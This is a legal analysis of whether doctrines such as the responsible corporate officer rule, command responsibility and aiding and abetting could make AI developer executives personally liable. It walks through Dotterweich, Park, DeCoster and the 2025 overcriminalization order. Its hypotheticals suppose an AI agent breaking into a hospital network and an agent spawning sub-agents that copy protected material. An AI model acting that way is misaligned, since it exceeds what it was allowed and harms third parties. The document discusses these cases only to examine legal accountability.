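# Can corporate officer liability reach the executives of AI developers?

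## What has to be proved before an executive is personally liable

Corporate officer liability is the personal legal responsibility of a company's senior officers, such as its chief executive or head of research, for harm that the company, its staff or its customers cause. Officers can be punished individually, including with prison. Three bodies of law matter most for the executives of AI developers. Under the responsible corporate officer (RCO) doctrine in US regulatory law, courts can convict an officer who had the authority to prevent or correct a company's offence and did not. Command responsibility, which began as military law, holds superiors liable for crimes by subordinates that the superiors failed to prevent or punish. Aiding and abetting is liability for helping someone else commit a crime, and both national and international courts apply it.

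In all three, someone other than the executive directly causes the harm. An executive who personally pays a bribe or forges a safety report can be held liable without any special doctrine. The difficult cases involve an executive who approved a release, signed a contract or left a warning unanswered.

### A guilty company and its officers

A company is a legal person, separate from its owners and managers. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. It was long unclear whether a company could also commit a crime. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English legal commentator, held that it could not, though its members could. The U.S. Supreme Court removed most of the doubt for federal law in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad had published a rate for shipping sugar between New York and Detroit, but refunded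 part of it so that a Detroit dealer would not switch to water transport. The Elkins Act of 1903 made such rebates a crime. The company objected that neither its board nor its shareholders had authorised any crime, and that a fine would punish innocent shareholders.

The justices rejected both points. Because a company acts only through its agents, they held, a court may attribute to it the knowledge and purposes of agents who act within their authority. They also reasoned that the rebate laws had proved unenforceable when only individuals faced punishment, because the companies kept the benefit. The current argument over AI executives often starts from the opposite concern, that fines on companies deter too little.

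The current federal test for corporate guilt is broad. According to the Congressional Research Service's overview *Corporate Criminal Liability*, a company is guilty if an employee or agent commits the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. An express order not to commit the crime is no defence. Many states use narrower tests, which may require misconduct by senior management.

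These rules make a company liable for its employees' crimes, but they don't make its chief executive liable for the company's. In the railroad case, the jury also convicted Fred Pomeroy, the assistant traffic manager, but he was one of the people who had handled the rebates. The court fined him $1,000 on each of six counts and fined the company $18,000 on each, for a company total of $108,000. The opinion records no charge against the railroad's president or directors.

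According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal prosecutor has three ways to hold an officer liable for a crime the officer did not personally commit. The prosecutor can prove that the officer joined a conspiracy, which makes the officer liable for the other conspirators' foreseeable crimes. The prosecutor can also prove that the officer ordered the crime, helped with it or covered it up. The least common way is the responsible corporate officer (RCO) doctrine, which applies when the officer was responsible for preventing the crime and failed to do so.

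### Four things a prosecutor has to connect

In most cases, a prosecutor must prove a predicate offence, an act or omission by the officer, a mental state, and a causal link between the officer's conduct and the harm. How much the prosecutor must show for each element varies greatly between doctrines.

The predicate offence is the underlying crime, committed by the company, a subordinate or a customer. Without it there is nothing for the officer to have helped or failed to stop. Conspiracy is an exception, since the agreement is itself the crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law* notes that aiding and abetting requires someone to actually commit the offence. This requirement can be hard to meet, because a chatbot can give disastrous advice without anyone having broken a criminal statute.

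Prosecutors must also prove the officer's own conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) states the general rule that a crime requires a voluntary act, or a failure to act where the law imposes a duty. Federal law punishes doctors and teachers, for example, who fail to make mandatory reports of child abuse. Executives mostly delegate, approve and decline to ask questions, so a case against one will often depend on whether a statute or the executive's role created a duty. Courts are wary of punishing pure inaction. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a person with a criminal record who had merely failed to register with the city of Los Angeles, because nothing in the circumstances gave notice of the duty. The head of a heavily regulated company would find it much harder to argue lack of notice.

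Causation matters most for crimes defined by a result, such as homicide, and the required causal link is looser for helpers and superiors. Antonio Coco, a legal scholar at the University of Essex, reports in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (2026) that tribunals ask whether the help had a substantial effect on the crime, and that the help may come long before it and from far away. Whether a commander's failure must have caused the subordinates' crimes remains disputed at the International Criminal Court (ICC). Under the responsible corporate officer (RCO) doctrine, liability depends mainly on the officer's position and power to prevent the violation.

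### The scale of mental states

Lawyers call the required state of mind *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". US federal statutes have no uniform vocabulary for it, but courts often look to the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) uses the Code's terms to rank four states of mind by blame, and treats strict liability as a separate category in which the state of mind is irrelevant. Suppose a company releases an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, and the agent breaks into a hospital's network.

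- Purpose: the executive approved the release in order to get into that network.
- Knowledge: the executive only wanted sales, but was practically certain that the agent would break into the hospital's network.
- Recklessness: testers had reported break-ins during trials, and the executive understood the danger and shipped the product anyway.
- Negligence: the executive never thought about break-ins, though a reasonable person in the job would have seen the risk.
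- Strict liability: a statute forbids the release of any agent that breaches outside systems and requires no mental state. An executive who ordered careful tests and suspected nothing could still be guilty.

That last statute is invented, but real strict liability statutes usually cover dangerous things such as explosives and toxic substances, on the theory that anyone who handles them should expect regulation. Lawyers call many of these crimes public welfare offences, and the RCO doctrine developed around them.

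"Knowingly" in a federal statute normally means that the person was aware of the facts, even if they did not know that those facts amounted to a crime. Many courts also treat wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of a fact one strongly suspects, as knowledge.

The line between recklessness and knowledge is especially hard to apply to AI companies because test results often come as rates. An executive who reads that a model assisted with a dangerous request in two of every hundred trials knows of a risk. With millions of users, that rate makes it almost certain that somebody will get such help, though the executive cannot say who or for what crime. It is far from clear that a court would call this knowledge of a crime rather than awareness of a risk, and several of the doctrines depend on that distinction.

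### Criminal and civil liability

In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and can ask for prison. In a civil case, an injured person usually sues for money and only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Most AI litigation so far is civil. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026), a study of corporate liability, lists claims that link chatbots to suicides, a murder, delusions and defamation.

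Civil courts can often hold a company liable without finding any individual at fault. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave about bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The claimant did not have to show that a particular employee was to blame. Shareholders can still sue directors on the company's behalf for poor oversight, but usually only money is at stake.

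### The international courts

International criminal law took its modern form after the Second World War, when the Allied powers tried leading Nazis at Nuremberg and established that individuals can be held personally liable for international crimes. The UN Security Council later set up tribunals for the former Yugoslavia (1993) and Rwanda (1994). Their judgments supply much of the law on when people are liable for helping others commit crimes or for crimes committed by their subordinates. A 1998 treaty, the Rome Statute, created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court in The Hague.

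The ICC tries only individuals, so no AI company can stand trial there. In the United States a company can plead guilty, pay and perhaps close the matter, but an ICC prosecutor who suspects a supplier of complicity has to name a person. The court also tries only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. A ransomware attack or a fatal product defect, however serious, falls outside its jurisdiction unless it forms part of one of those crimes. Coco points out that the Rome Statute, which governs the court, generally requires intent and knowledge, so recklessness will not usually be enough, although the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians.

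### Who does what with a model

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, separates the different jobs that the term "AI company" covers. A creator builds a model and chooses its training data and fine-tuning. An operator is a creator that also offers the model to the public through its own interface, so it can watch how people use the model and intervene. An integrator builds somebody else's model into its own service, as a bank might for customer support. The user types the request.

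These roles determine what an executive could have known and stopped. A company that hosts its own chatbot can, in principle, see a user planning a crime. If the same company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download, it is still the model's creator but can no longer see how people use it. That weakens any claim that its executives knew of a particular crime. The decision to release the model also matters more, because they cannot take it back.

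Three fact patterns cover most of the ways in which these companies could become involved in serious harm.

An AI system can do damage while under its developer's control and without an outsider directing it. The nearest precedents involve cars. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, but a jury acquitted the company. When an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty.

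In misuse cases, a customer uses the system to commit a crime, such as writing scam messages with a chatbot or getting working malware for extortion. The dispute is about what the company's people knew and wanted. Just Security contrasts two older cases. Prosecutors won convictions of executives at Backpage, a website whose staff edited prostitution advertisements to evade detection. Four days into the trial, they dropped their case against FedEx, which had shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies on the same terms as any other parcel.

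In the third pattern, an abusive government or armed group buys a system, perhaps for surveillance or targeting, and uses it in international crimes. Coco gives the example of a supplier that keeps maintaining an AI system despite knowing that the client intends to use it criminally. Of the three patterns, this is the only one in which the ICC is an obvious forum.

### Why AI strains the scheme

An AI system has no guilt of its own. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes it as property that nobody can charge or sue. In the paper's hypothetical example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer sold a general-purpose tool, and the software that did the copying has no mind in the legal sense.

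This can remove the predicate offence on which an executive's liability would depend. Aiding and abetting requires someone else's crime, and command responsibility requires subordinates who commit crimes. Coco argues that if a fully autonomous system did everything, there was no criminal to help and no subordinate to control. The problem is largely confined to harm by the developer's own system, because the other two patterns include a human wrongdoer. Even then, a person who deliberately uses an AI system to kill is a direct perpetrator, much as if they had used a gun, and a legislature can define an offence that the company itself commits. Some scholars would go further and treat an AI's acts as the company's own.

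Another difficulty is what Coco and others call the problem of many hands. Programmers, data suppliers, managers, military buyers and operators all shape what a system does, some of them years before any harm. Petrin describes US decisions that get around a version of this problem for companies by adding together what several employees knew and treating the total as the company's state of mind. This doesn't work against an individual, who must personally have whatever mental state the offence requires. A large laboratory could therefore be liable for a release about which no single officer knew enough to be guilty. Blame may instead fall on the person closest to the harm, which is how Mukherjee and Chang read the Uber case.

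The remaining difficulty is foresight, because modern models give different answers to the same question and show abilities that their makers did not expect. Just Security concludes that this unpredictability arguably shields developers wherever a crime requires knowledge or intent. Petrin, however, argues that true gaps in accountability are probably rare, because harm can generally be traced to some failure in design, testing, warning or supervision. He allows for two such gaps: harm that nobody could have foreseen despite reasonable care, and offences that require a specific intent or knowledge that no person behind the system had. He is writing about companies, though, and mostly about civil claims. The second gap is much wider for an executive facing a criminal charge, because many of the serious crimes require that kind of intent or knowledge. But an executive who has read testers'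 written report of a behaviour cannot easily call it unforeseeable.

The table compares the main doctrines. The federal rows draw on the Congressional Research Service and Just Security, and the international rows draw mainly on Coco. "Effective control" means the material ability to prevent or punish a subordinate's crimes, regardless of the superior's formal title.

| Doctrine | Predicate offence | Link to the officer | Mental state |
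|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless offence charged directly (US) | None beyond the officer's own crime | The officer's decision caused the harm | Awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk |
| Conspiracy (US federal) | The agreement itself; also crimes by co-conspirators that further it | Joined the agreement | Intent that the planned crime happen; further crimes need only be foreseeable |
| Aiding and abetting (US federal) | A crime by another person or the company | An act that furthers the crime | Knowledge of the crime and intent to facilitate it |
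| Responsible corporate officer (US) | A regulatory offence by the company | Authority to prevent or promptly correct the offence, and failure to do so | No proof of knowledge required |
| Aiding and abetting (customary international law) | An international crime by another person | A substantial contribution, possibly remote in time and place | Knowledge that the act assists the crime |
| Aiding and abetting (Rome Statute) | A core crime, committed or attempted | Assistance with the crime | Purpose of facilitating the crime |
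| Contribution to a group crime (Rome Statute) | A core crime by a group with a common purpose | An intentional contribution | Aim of furthering the group's criminal activity, or knowledge that it intends the crime |
| Command responsibility | Crimes by subordinates | Effective control, and failure to prevent or punish | Knew or had reason to know; at the ICC, "should have known" for military commanders, and knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information for civilian superiors |

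## How the responsible corporate officer doctrine works

The responsible corporate officer (RCO) doctrine requires less proof of an executive's state of mind than any other way of holding the executive criminally liable for someone else's act. The Supreme Court built the doctrine in two cases decided 32 years apart, one about mislabelled pills and the other about rodents in a warehouse. Judges still disagree about whether it punishes executives for negligence or comes closer to punishing them for the position they hold.

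Both cases arose under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers. The Act makes it a crime to ship adulterated or misbranded food and drugs across state lines. The basic offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, and prosecutors don't have to prove any mental state. It becomes a felony, with a maximum of three years, if the offender intended to defraud or mislead, or already had a conviction under the Act.

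### Dotterweich and the "responsible share"

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them on. Prosecutors charged him and the company together. *Adulteration and misbranding of digitalis tablets*, the official notice of the case held by the National Library of Medicine, lists a heart medicine and a laxative among the products. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich on three counts, and the trial court fined him $500 on each and gave him 60 days' probation. An appeals court overturned the conviction, reasoning that only the company was the "person" who had broken the law.

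In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restored Dotterweich's conviction under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that a company can act only through individuals. If the Act reached companies alone, he argued, dishonest traders could treat the fines as a licence fee. Congress had deliberately dropped the usual requirement that an offender be aware of doing wrong. It had placed the risk of bad drugs on people who could at least find out about the goods, rather than on the public, who could not. The crime therefore covered everyone with "a responsible share in the furtherance of the transaction". Frankfurter refused to say which employees that meant, because he thought any formula would do more harm than good, and left the matter to prosecutors, trial judges and juries.

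Frank Murphy, dissenting with three colleagues, objected that there was no evidence Dotterweich had known of the shipments. He pointed out that Congress knew how to make officers liable when it wanted to. The antitrust laws, for example, expressly cover directors and officers who authorise, order or carry out a violation. Early drafts of the 1938 Act contained a similar clause, but Congress deleted it. A Senate report on one of those drafts explained that the clause should not apply to a director who merely authorised lawful work that a subordinate then did unlawfully.

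Frankfurter answered that officers had been liable under the older food and drug law of 1906, and that Congress had plainly meant to tighten that law in 1938. This is persuasive about Congress's purpose, but Murphy had the stronger argument on the text, since the majority could rely only on the words "any person". Murphy also complained that the Court had left officers to guess who was at risk, and the justices had to return to that problem more than thirty years later.

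### Park and the Baltimore warehouse

John Park was president and chief executive of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about Acme's Philadelphia warehouse, where inspectors had found rodent nests, droppings and gnawed holes among the bales of flour. In late 1971 inspectors spent 12 days at Acme's Baltimore warehouse and found similar conditions. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. When inspectors returned to Baltimore that March, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found food contaminated by rodents.

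Prosecutors charged Acme and Park on five counts. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and was the only witness for the defence. He testified that he left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the January letter, he had spoken to the vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating and would correct the problem. He said he didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive. On cross-examination he conceded that almost the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities, that the system "wasn't working perfectly", and that as chief executive he was responsible for any result in the company. The jury convicted him on every count, and the court fined him $50 a count, or $250 in all.

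An appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors that they must find some wrongful act by Park himself. In *United States v. Park* (1975), a six-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the conviction and set out the test that courts still use. The prosecution has a sufficient case if it shows that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that the officer failed to do so. That failure also establishes the causal link between the officer and the offence. Chief Justice Warren Burger described a duty to seek out and remedy violations and, above all, to put measures in place to prevent them.

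Under this test, a job title alone isn't enough to convict. The jury had heard an Acme bylaw that gave the chief executive "general and active supervision" of the business. Burger wrote that juries may demand more than bylaws before they convict, but this jury also had the letters. The majority allowed prosecutors to use the 1970 warning about Philadelphia to rebut Park's claim that he could safely rely on his staff. *Park* is the leading authority for convicting an officer who knew nothing, but Park himself had received a written warning about the Philadelphia warehouse before the Baltimore inspections began, and another about Baltimore before the conduct in the fifth count.

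Potter Stewart dissented with two colleagues because he objected to how the trial judge had instructed the jury. He agreed with the majority's rule, which he read as requiring a breach of a duty of care and described as "the language of negligence". But the judge had told jurors to decide whether Park had "a responsible relation to the situation" and had refused to define the phrase. Stewart thought this amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty. He also warned that, although Park's fine was small, a second conviction under the same loose instruction would be a felony. The majority never said whether it accepted Stewart's description of its rule as negligence.

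### When the officer was powerless

The majority in *Park* allowed one defence. The Act does not require what is "objectively impossible", so an officer may claim that they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation.

An officer who claims to have been powerless to prevent the violation must produce some evidence of it. Once there is such evidence, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the officer did have that power. If the jury is left with a reasonable doubt on that question, the officer should be acquitted.

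A chief executive who delegates a task is not powerless, because he can usually replace the delegate or change the system. The majority was willing to assume that no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, but said it did not follow that Park couldn't maintain basic sanitation in 16 warehouses. His lawyers never asked for a jury instruction on powerlessness, so the justices left open whether his evidence would have justified one. The defence probably helps middle managers more than chief executives. A warehouse manager could argue that he was powerless because his superiors refused to pay for repairs, but the person who made that decision could not.

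*Park* leaves unclear whether an officer must be negligent to be guilty, or whether the only excuse is that preventing the violation was impossible. Suppose an officer takes every precaution a reasonable person would take, and the food is contaminated anyway, although a more expensive system would have caught it. The officer is innocent under the first reading and guilty under the second.

### DeCoster: prison without knowledge

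That question became pressing when two executives, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, went to prison. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006, some tests of the hens and barns were positive for salmonella, and positive results became more frequent up to the autumn of 2010. Before July 2010, no rule required the company to test eggs after a positive result from a barn, and it had tested its eggs only once, in April 2009, with a negative result.

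In 2010 contaminated eggs made roughly 56,000 people in the United States ill, by the estimate of the federal public health agency, the CDC, and officials traced the outbreak to Quality Egg. FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. The company's eggs tested positive for salmonella at about 39 times the national rate.

Quality Egg pleaded guilty to bribing a federal inspector, to selling misbranded eggs with intent to defraud and to the misdemeanour of shipping adulterated food. The DeCosters pleaded guilty only to the misdemeanour, as responsible corporate officers. Prosecutors agreed that their investigation had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge still sentenced father and son each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. He called their safety and sanitation procedures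 "egregious" and found they had known that employees were deceiving and bribing inspectors.

The DeCosters appealed against the prison terms, and lost by two votes to one in the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a decision of the federal appeals court whose territory includes Iowa. Each of the three judges wrote an opinion, and they disagreed about whose fault the doctrine punishes:

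- Diana Murphy, who wrote the lead opinion, held that this was not vicarious liability, which means liability for another person's conduct because of one's relationship to that person. An officer is punished for their own failure to prevent or remedy the conditions, and on this record the DeCosters had been negligent.
- Raymond Gruender agreed with the result but went further on the law. He read *Park* as requiring proof of negligence in every such case, because prison for purely vicarious liability would raise serious constitutional doubts.
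- Arlen Beam, dissenting, thought that the trial judge had in fact applied vicarious liability. The DeCosters had hired staff and supervisors to deal with a bacterium that is hard to keep out of any egg farm, and the government had conceded that nobody knew of the contamination. In his view there was no guilty mind, and perhaps not even negligence.

Two of the three judges therefore had serious constitutional doubts about imprisoning an officer who was not personally at fault. The court upheld the prison terms because both judges in the majority found that the DeCosters had been negligent. The usual summary of the decision, that an executive can go to prison for a crime that requires no knowledge, is accurate but omits this finding, which makes the decision narrower.

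The trial judge also made that finding in an unusual way, at sentencing and on a balance of probabilities, as both defendants had agreed in their plea deals. If Gruender is right about *Park*, prosecutors in a contested trial would have to prove negligence to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

The DeCosters asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Justice Department opposed the request in April 2017, early in the first Trump administration (Food Safety News, *Trump's acting solicitor opposes high court review for DeCoster*, 2017). The Court denied the petition on 22 May, leaving the disagreement over negligence unresolved (U.S. Supreme Court docket, 2017).

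### The due process objection

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away a person's liberty without due process of law. Critics of the RCO doctrine argue that this rules out prison for someone with no personal guilt. The Supreme Court has never banned strict liability crimes, but two of its decisions largely confine them to public welfare offences, which are regulatory crimes involving food, drugs and similar dangers.

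In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector took rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them, believing the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge would not let the jury consider that belief. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that courts should not drop the requirement of intent from a crime like theft merely because Congress did not mention it. The Court accepted that public welfare offences may not require intent, partly because the penalties are commonly small and a conviction does not gravely damage the offender's reputation.

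*Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned a rifle that could fire automatically because somebody had modified it. The law required owners to register automatic weapons, and Harold Staples said he had not known his was one. The government argued that guns, like drugs or hand grenades, are dangerous enough to put any owner on notice of regulation. The justices disagreed because many Americans lawfully own ordinary guns, and they held that prosecutors had to prove Staples knew his rifle could fire automatically. They also thought a possible ten-year sentence was a poor fit for a public welfare offence.

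Beam relied heavily on *Staples* in his *DeCoster* dissent. He argued that the food and drug misdemeanour does not expressly exclude a mental state, so courts should presume that it requires one, at least before they send anyone to prison. Diana Murphy replied that under *Staples* judges should consider the kind of statute and the goods it regulates, and that these goods were food. *Park* had already settled what this statute requires. She also cited a 1943 appeal in which the Third Circuit upheld three months in prison for a company president who had shipped adulterated eggs. That court reasoned that guilty knowledge would often be so hard to prove that requiring it would make enforcement nearly impossible.

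Congress has had opportunities to change the rule. In 1948 the Senate voted to limit criminal liability under the Act to violations committed wilfully or through gross negligence, but negotiators from the two chambers removed the change. In *Park*, the majority responded to the criticism that the rule is harsh by noting that officers voluntarily take these positions in businesses on which the public's health depends.

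These replies refute the claim that an officer can never be guilty without knowledge, but they are less convincing about prison. Neither Dotterweich nor Park was sent to prison, so the Supreme Court did not have to justify a prison sentence in either case. In a 1999 case about a city ordinance in Jacksonville, Florida, the Eleventh Circuit said that due process forbids imprisonment without some "personal blameworthiness more than a 'responsible relation'". A finding of negligence meets that requirement. An officer sentenced to prison without such a finding would have a serious argument on appeal.

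### Exclusion from the industry

The assumption that these convictions do little lasting damage is doubtful in the drug industry. Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell were executives of the Purdue Frederick Company when its employees marketed the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than other drugs. The company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding and paid about $600 million. The three men pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding, admitting only that they had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the false marketing. Each was fined $5,000 and sentenced to probation and 400 hours of community service, and together they had to give up about $34.5 million in pay.

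The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then excluded them from federal health programmes, so those programmes would not pay for goods or services the men provided. Exclusion for such a misdemeanour usually lasts three years. HHS first set the period at 20 years, cut it to 15 because the men had helped law enforcement, and then cut it to 12 on an internal appeal.

In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that HHS could exclude the executives. The statute covers a "misdemeanor relating to fraud", and the executives argued that their offence did not qualify because it required no dishonesty. The court disagreed because the facts behind the conviction involved fraud by the company. But it found that HHS had not explained why it chose 12 years, and sent the case back for a better explanation. The long exclusions that HHS cited as precedents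 had all started from a five-year minimum, and they involved felonies or prison terms for defrauding Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

The executives also objected on due process grounds, since a conviction that required no guilty mind could now end a career. The judges held that exclusion is not a criminal punishment and that the government may refuse to do business with officers who failed to stop a fraud against it. This distinction is legally sound, but exclusion is likely to matter far more to the officer than a $5,000 fine. In *DeCoster*, by contrast, the Eighth Circuit noted that the record showed no civil sanctions beyond the sentence, and it counted that in favour of the convictions.

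### Statutes that name the officer

Congress wrote a different form of the doctrine into the criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act, which define "person" to include "any responsible corporate officer". That wording removes the problem Frank Murphy saw in 1943, because officers can read in the statute that they are at risk. Prosecutors must also still prove the mental state that each offence requires. Under the Clean Water Act, a first offence carries up to a year in prison if the breach was negligent and up to three years if it was knowing.

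Thomas Iverson, the defendant in *United States v. Iverson* (1998), was president of a company that made cleaning chemicals and poured its wastewater into the sewer. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him as a responsible officer if he knew about the discharges, had the authority and capacity to prevent them, and failed to do so. The Ninth Circuit approved the instruction. It held that an officer with authority to control the activity counts as a responsible officer, even if he never used that authority and had no express duty to oversee the activity.

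Courts have not been entirely consistent about the mental state an officer must have. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co.* (1991), a case under the hazardous waste law, the First Circuit overturned a company president's conviction because the jury might have treated his position as a substitute for knowledge. In the same year, the Tenth Circuit suggested in *United States v. Brittain* that a court could impute an employee's wilfulness or negligence to a responsible officer under the Clean Water Act. That remark was not necessary to the decision, since Brittain was personally at fault. The First Circuit's view also fits the statutes better, because grading offences as negligent or knowing would have little point if a senior officer automatically took on the state of mind of the employee who committed the violation.

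### Consent, connivance or neglect in Britain

British statutes usually set out officers' liability in a standard clause, and the best-known example is section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. If a company commits a safety offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, or because of that officer's neglect, the officer is also guilty and can go to prison for up to two years.

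Consent means knowing the relevant facts and agreeing that the business should carry on in that way. Connivance means knowing what is happening and letting it continue. Neglect is the widest of the three and requires no knowledge. In *R v P Ltd* (2007), the trial judge ruled that prosecutors must show that a director had turned a blind eye. The Court of Appeal said this was too strict, and that it was enough that the circumstances should have prompted the director to check whether proper safety procedures were in place.

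This comes close to Gruender's reading of *Park*, and the DeCosters might well have been guilty under a clause of this kind. But under such a clause the prosecution must always prove the officer's fault, whereas under *Park* it can prove just that the officer had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to do so. British prosecutors must also prove that the company committed the offence, while the American jury that convicted Dotterweich had been unable to agree on a verdict for his company.

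In practice the British test can still be easy to meet. In *R v Chargot* (2008), a case about the death of a dumper truck driver, the House of Lords held that connivance or neglect may be easy to infer when the danger came from something under the officer's direction or control. Parliament also words the clause differently for different crimes. Under the Bribery Act 2010, for instance, an officer is liable for the company's bribery only if they consented to it or connived in it, so careless supervision isn't enough.

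### How often prosecutors use it

Marler Blog's *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*, a 2026 post by a lawyer who sues food companies, is the nearest thing to a count, though it covers only food. It lists 18 criminal cases against American food businesses and their executives since the late 1980s. Twelve people went to prison, most of whom had done something plainly dishonest, such as shipping peanut paste they knew had tested positive for salmonella. The DeCosters are the clearest example of executives imprisoned on the RCO theory alone. The list has no confirmed example since then, although one executive's sentence was never made public.

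Other officers who pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour stayed out of prison. Eric and Ryan Jensen grew cantaloupes that killed 33 people in a listeria outbreak, and prosecutors presented no evidence that the brothers knew of the contamination. They received five years' probation, with the first six months in home detention. Paul Kruse, the former president of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, paid a $100,000 fine after a jury failed to agree on fraud charges.

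Marler Blog concludes that the number of victims matters less to prosecutors than whether they can prove that somebody lied. McGuireWoods, a law firm that defends companies, describes much the same practice in a client note, Subject to Inquiry's *Executive Order on Overcriminalization* (2025). The firm says the Justice Department has rarely brought the misdemeanour against people who had no criminal intent, and has more often used the charge as a compromise when it had evidence of a felony but was not sure it would win at trial. The Jensens look like an exception.

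The food list leaves out cases involving drugs and medical devices. In 2011, a federal court in Pennsylvania upheld a nine-month sentence for an executive who had taken part in decisions to run unauthorised clinical trials on people. The FDA had said the year before that it would press prosecutors to bring more misdemeanour cases against executives, as The Tan Sheet reported in *Misdemeanor Charges Drive FDA's Park Doctrine Enforcement* (2010). The food list, at least, shows no large increase in prison sentences after that.

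### The 2025 order on regulatory crimes

On 9 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which makes it federal policy to disfavour criminal enforcement of regulatory offences, especially strict liability offences. Under the order, prosecutors should focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful, and agencies should consider civil or administrative penalties first for strict liability offences.

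Under the order, an agency should weigh several factors before sending a case to the Justice Department: the harm or risk, the defendant's possible gain, the defendant's specialised knowledge or licence, and any evidence that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The order also gave agencies a year to list the regulatory crimes they can enforce, and it strongly discourages prosecution of crimes not on the lists. It does not apply to immigration enforcement or to laws and regulations related to national security or defence.

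The order's definition of a regulatory offence fits the RCO doctrine awkwardly. It covers "a Federal regulation that is enforceable by a criminal penalty", but the misdemeanour in *Park* is in a statute. Marler Blog has asked the attorney general to confirm in writing that the order does not cover that misdemeanour. A charge of simply shipping contaminated food seems to fall outside the definition, but a charge that depends on a detailed FDA rule may fall inside it.

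The lists came out in the spring of 2026. The Department of Justice (2026) identified 62 offences of its own and adopted the order's four factors as its general policy for prosecuting regulatory crimes. HHS (2026) listed 26 offences, including 14 that belonged to the FDA, seven of which were strict liability. HHS promised to prioritise intentional, knowing or wilful misconduct and to consider alternatives to strict liability prosecution "where appropriate". The Environmental Protection Agency published its own list on the same day, 8 May, according to Liskow & Lewis' *EPA Releases Report on Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026).

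The Justice Department dissolved the Consumer Protection Branch, the office that handled these cases, in September 2025. Twenty-three of its prosecutors moved to a new health and safety unit in the Criminal Division. Strict liability charges have continued. In May 2026 a cheese company, Abuelito Cheese, pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour over a fatal listeria outbreak and agreed to pay about $1.1 million. Because the defendant was a company, the case is little evidence of whether prosecutors would now bring the same charge against an officer who knew nothing of the violation.

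Lawyers disagree about how much protection the order gives executives. The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Takes Aim at Regulatory Overcriminalization* suggests that the order may weaken enforcement of the *Park* doctrine, but will matter less in heavily regulated industries, where prosecutors can presume that people know the rules. McGuireWoods sees a risk for individuals, because if prosecutors stop offering the misdemeanour as a compromise, they may charge more felonies, and individuals have fewer ways than companies to settle a case without a conviction.

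The order changes enforcement policy but not the statutes or *Park*. It creates no rights that a defendant could rely on in court, and a later president can withdraw it. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) notes that the order revives one from the last days of the first Trump administration that President Biden revoked within months. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a new administration in 2029 could still prosecute an officer for a violation in 2026.

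## Whether the responsible officer doctrine reaches AI executives today

Under *Park*, an officer can be guilty only if the company has committed an offence that the officer had the power to prevent or correct. How far the doctrine reaches into AI therefore depends on which crimes an AI company can commit. Companies that use AI in medicine or to make food and drugs can commit crimes under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It is much harder to find a crime that would apply to a company whose main product is a general-purpose chatbot or coding agent.

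### An AI medical device under the Park test

The Act's definition of a medical device covers software intended to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some health software in 2016, such as programs that encourage healthy habits, but a program that checks medical images for disease is still a device. Before selling such a program, a company usually has to notify the FDA and obtain clearance. It needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already approved a plan for that change.

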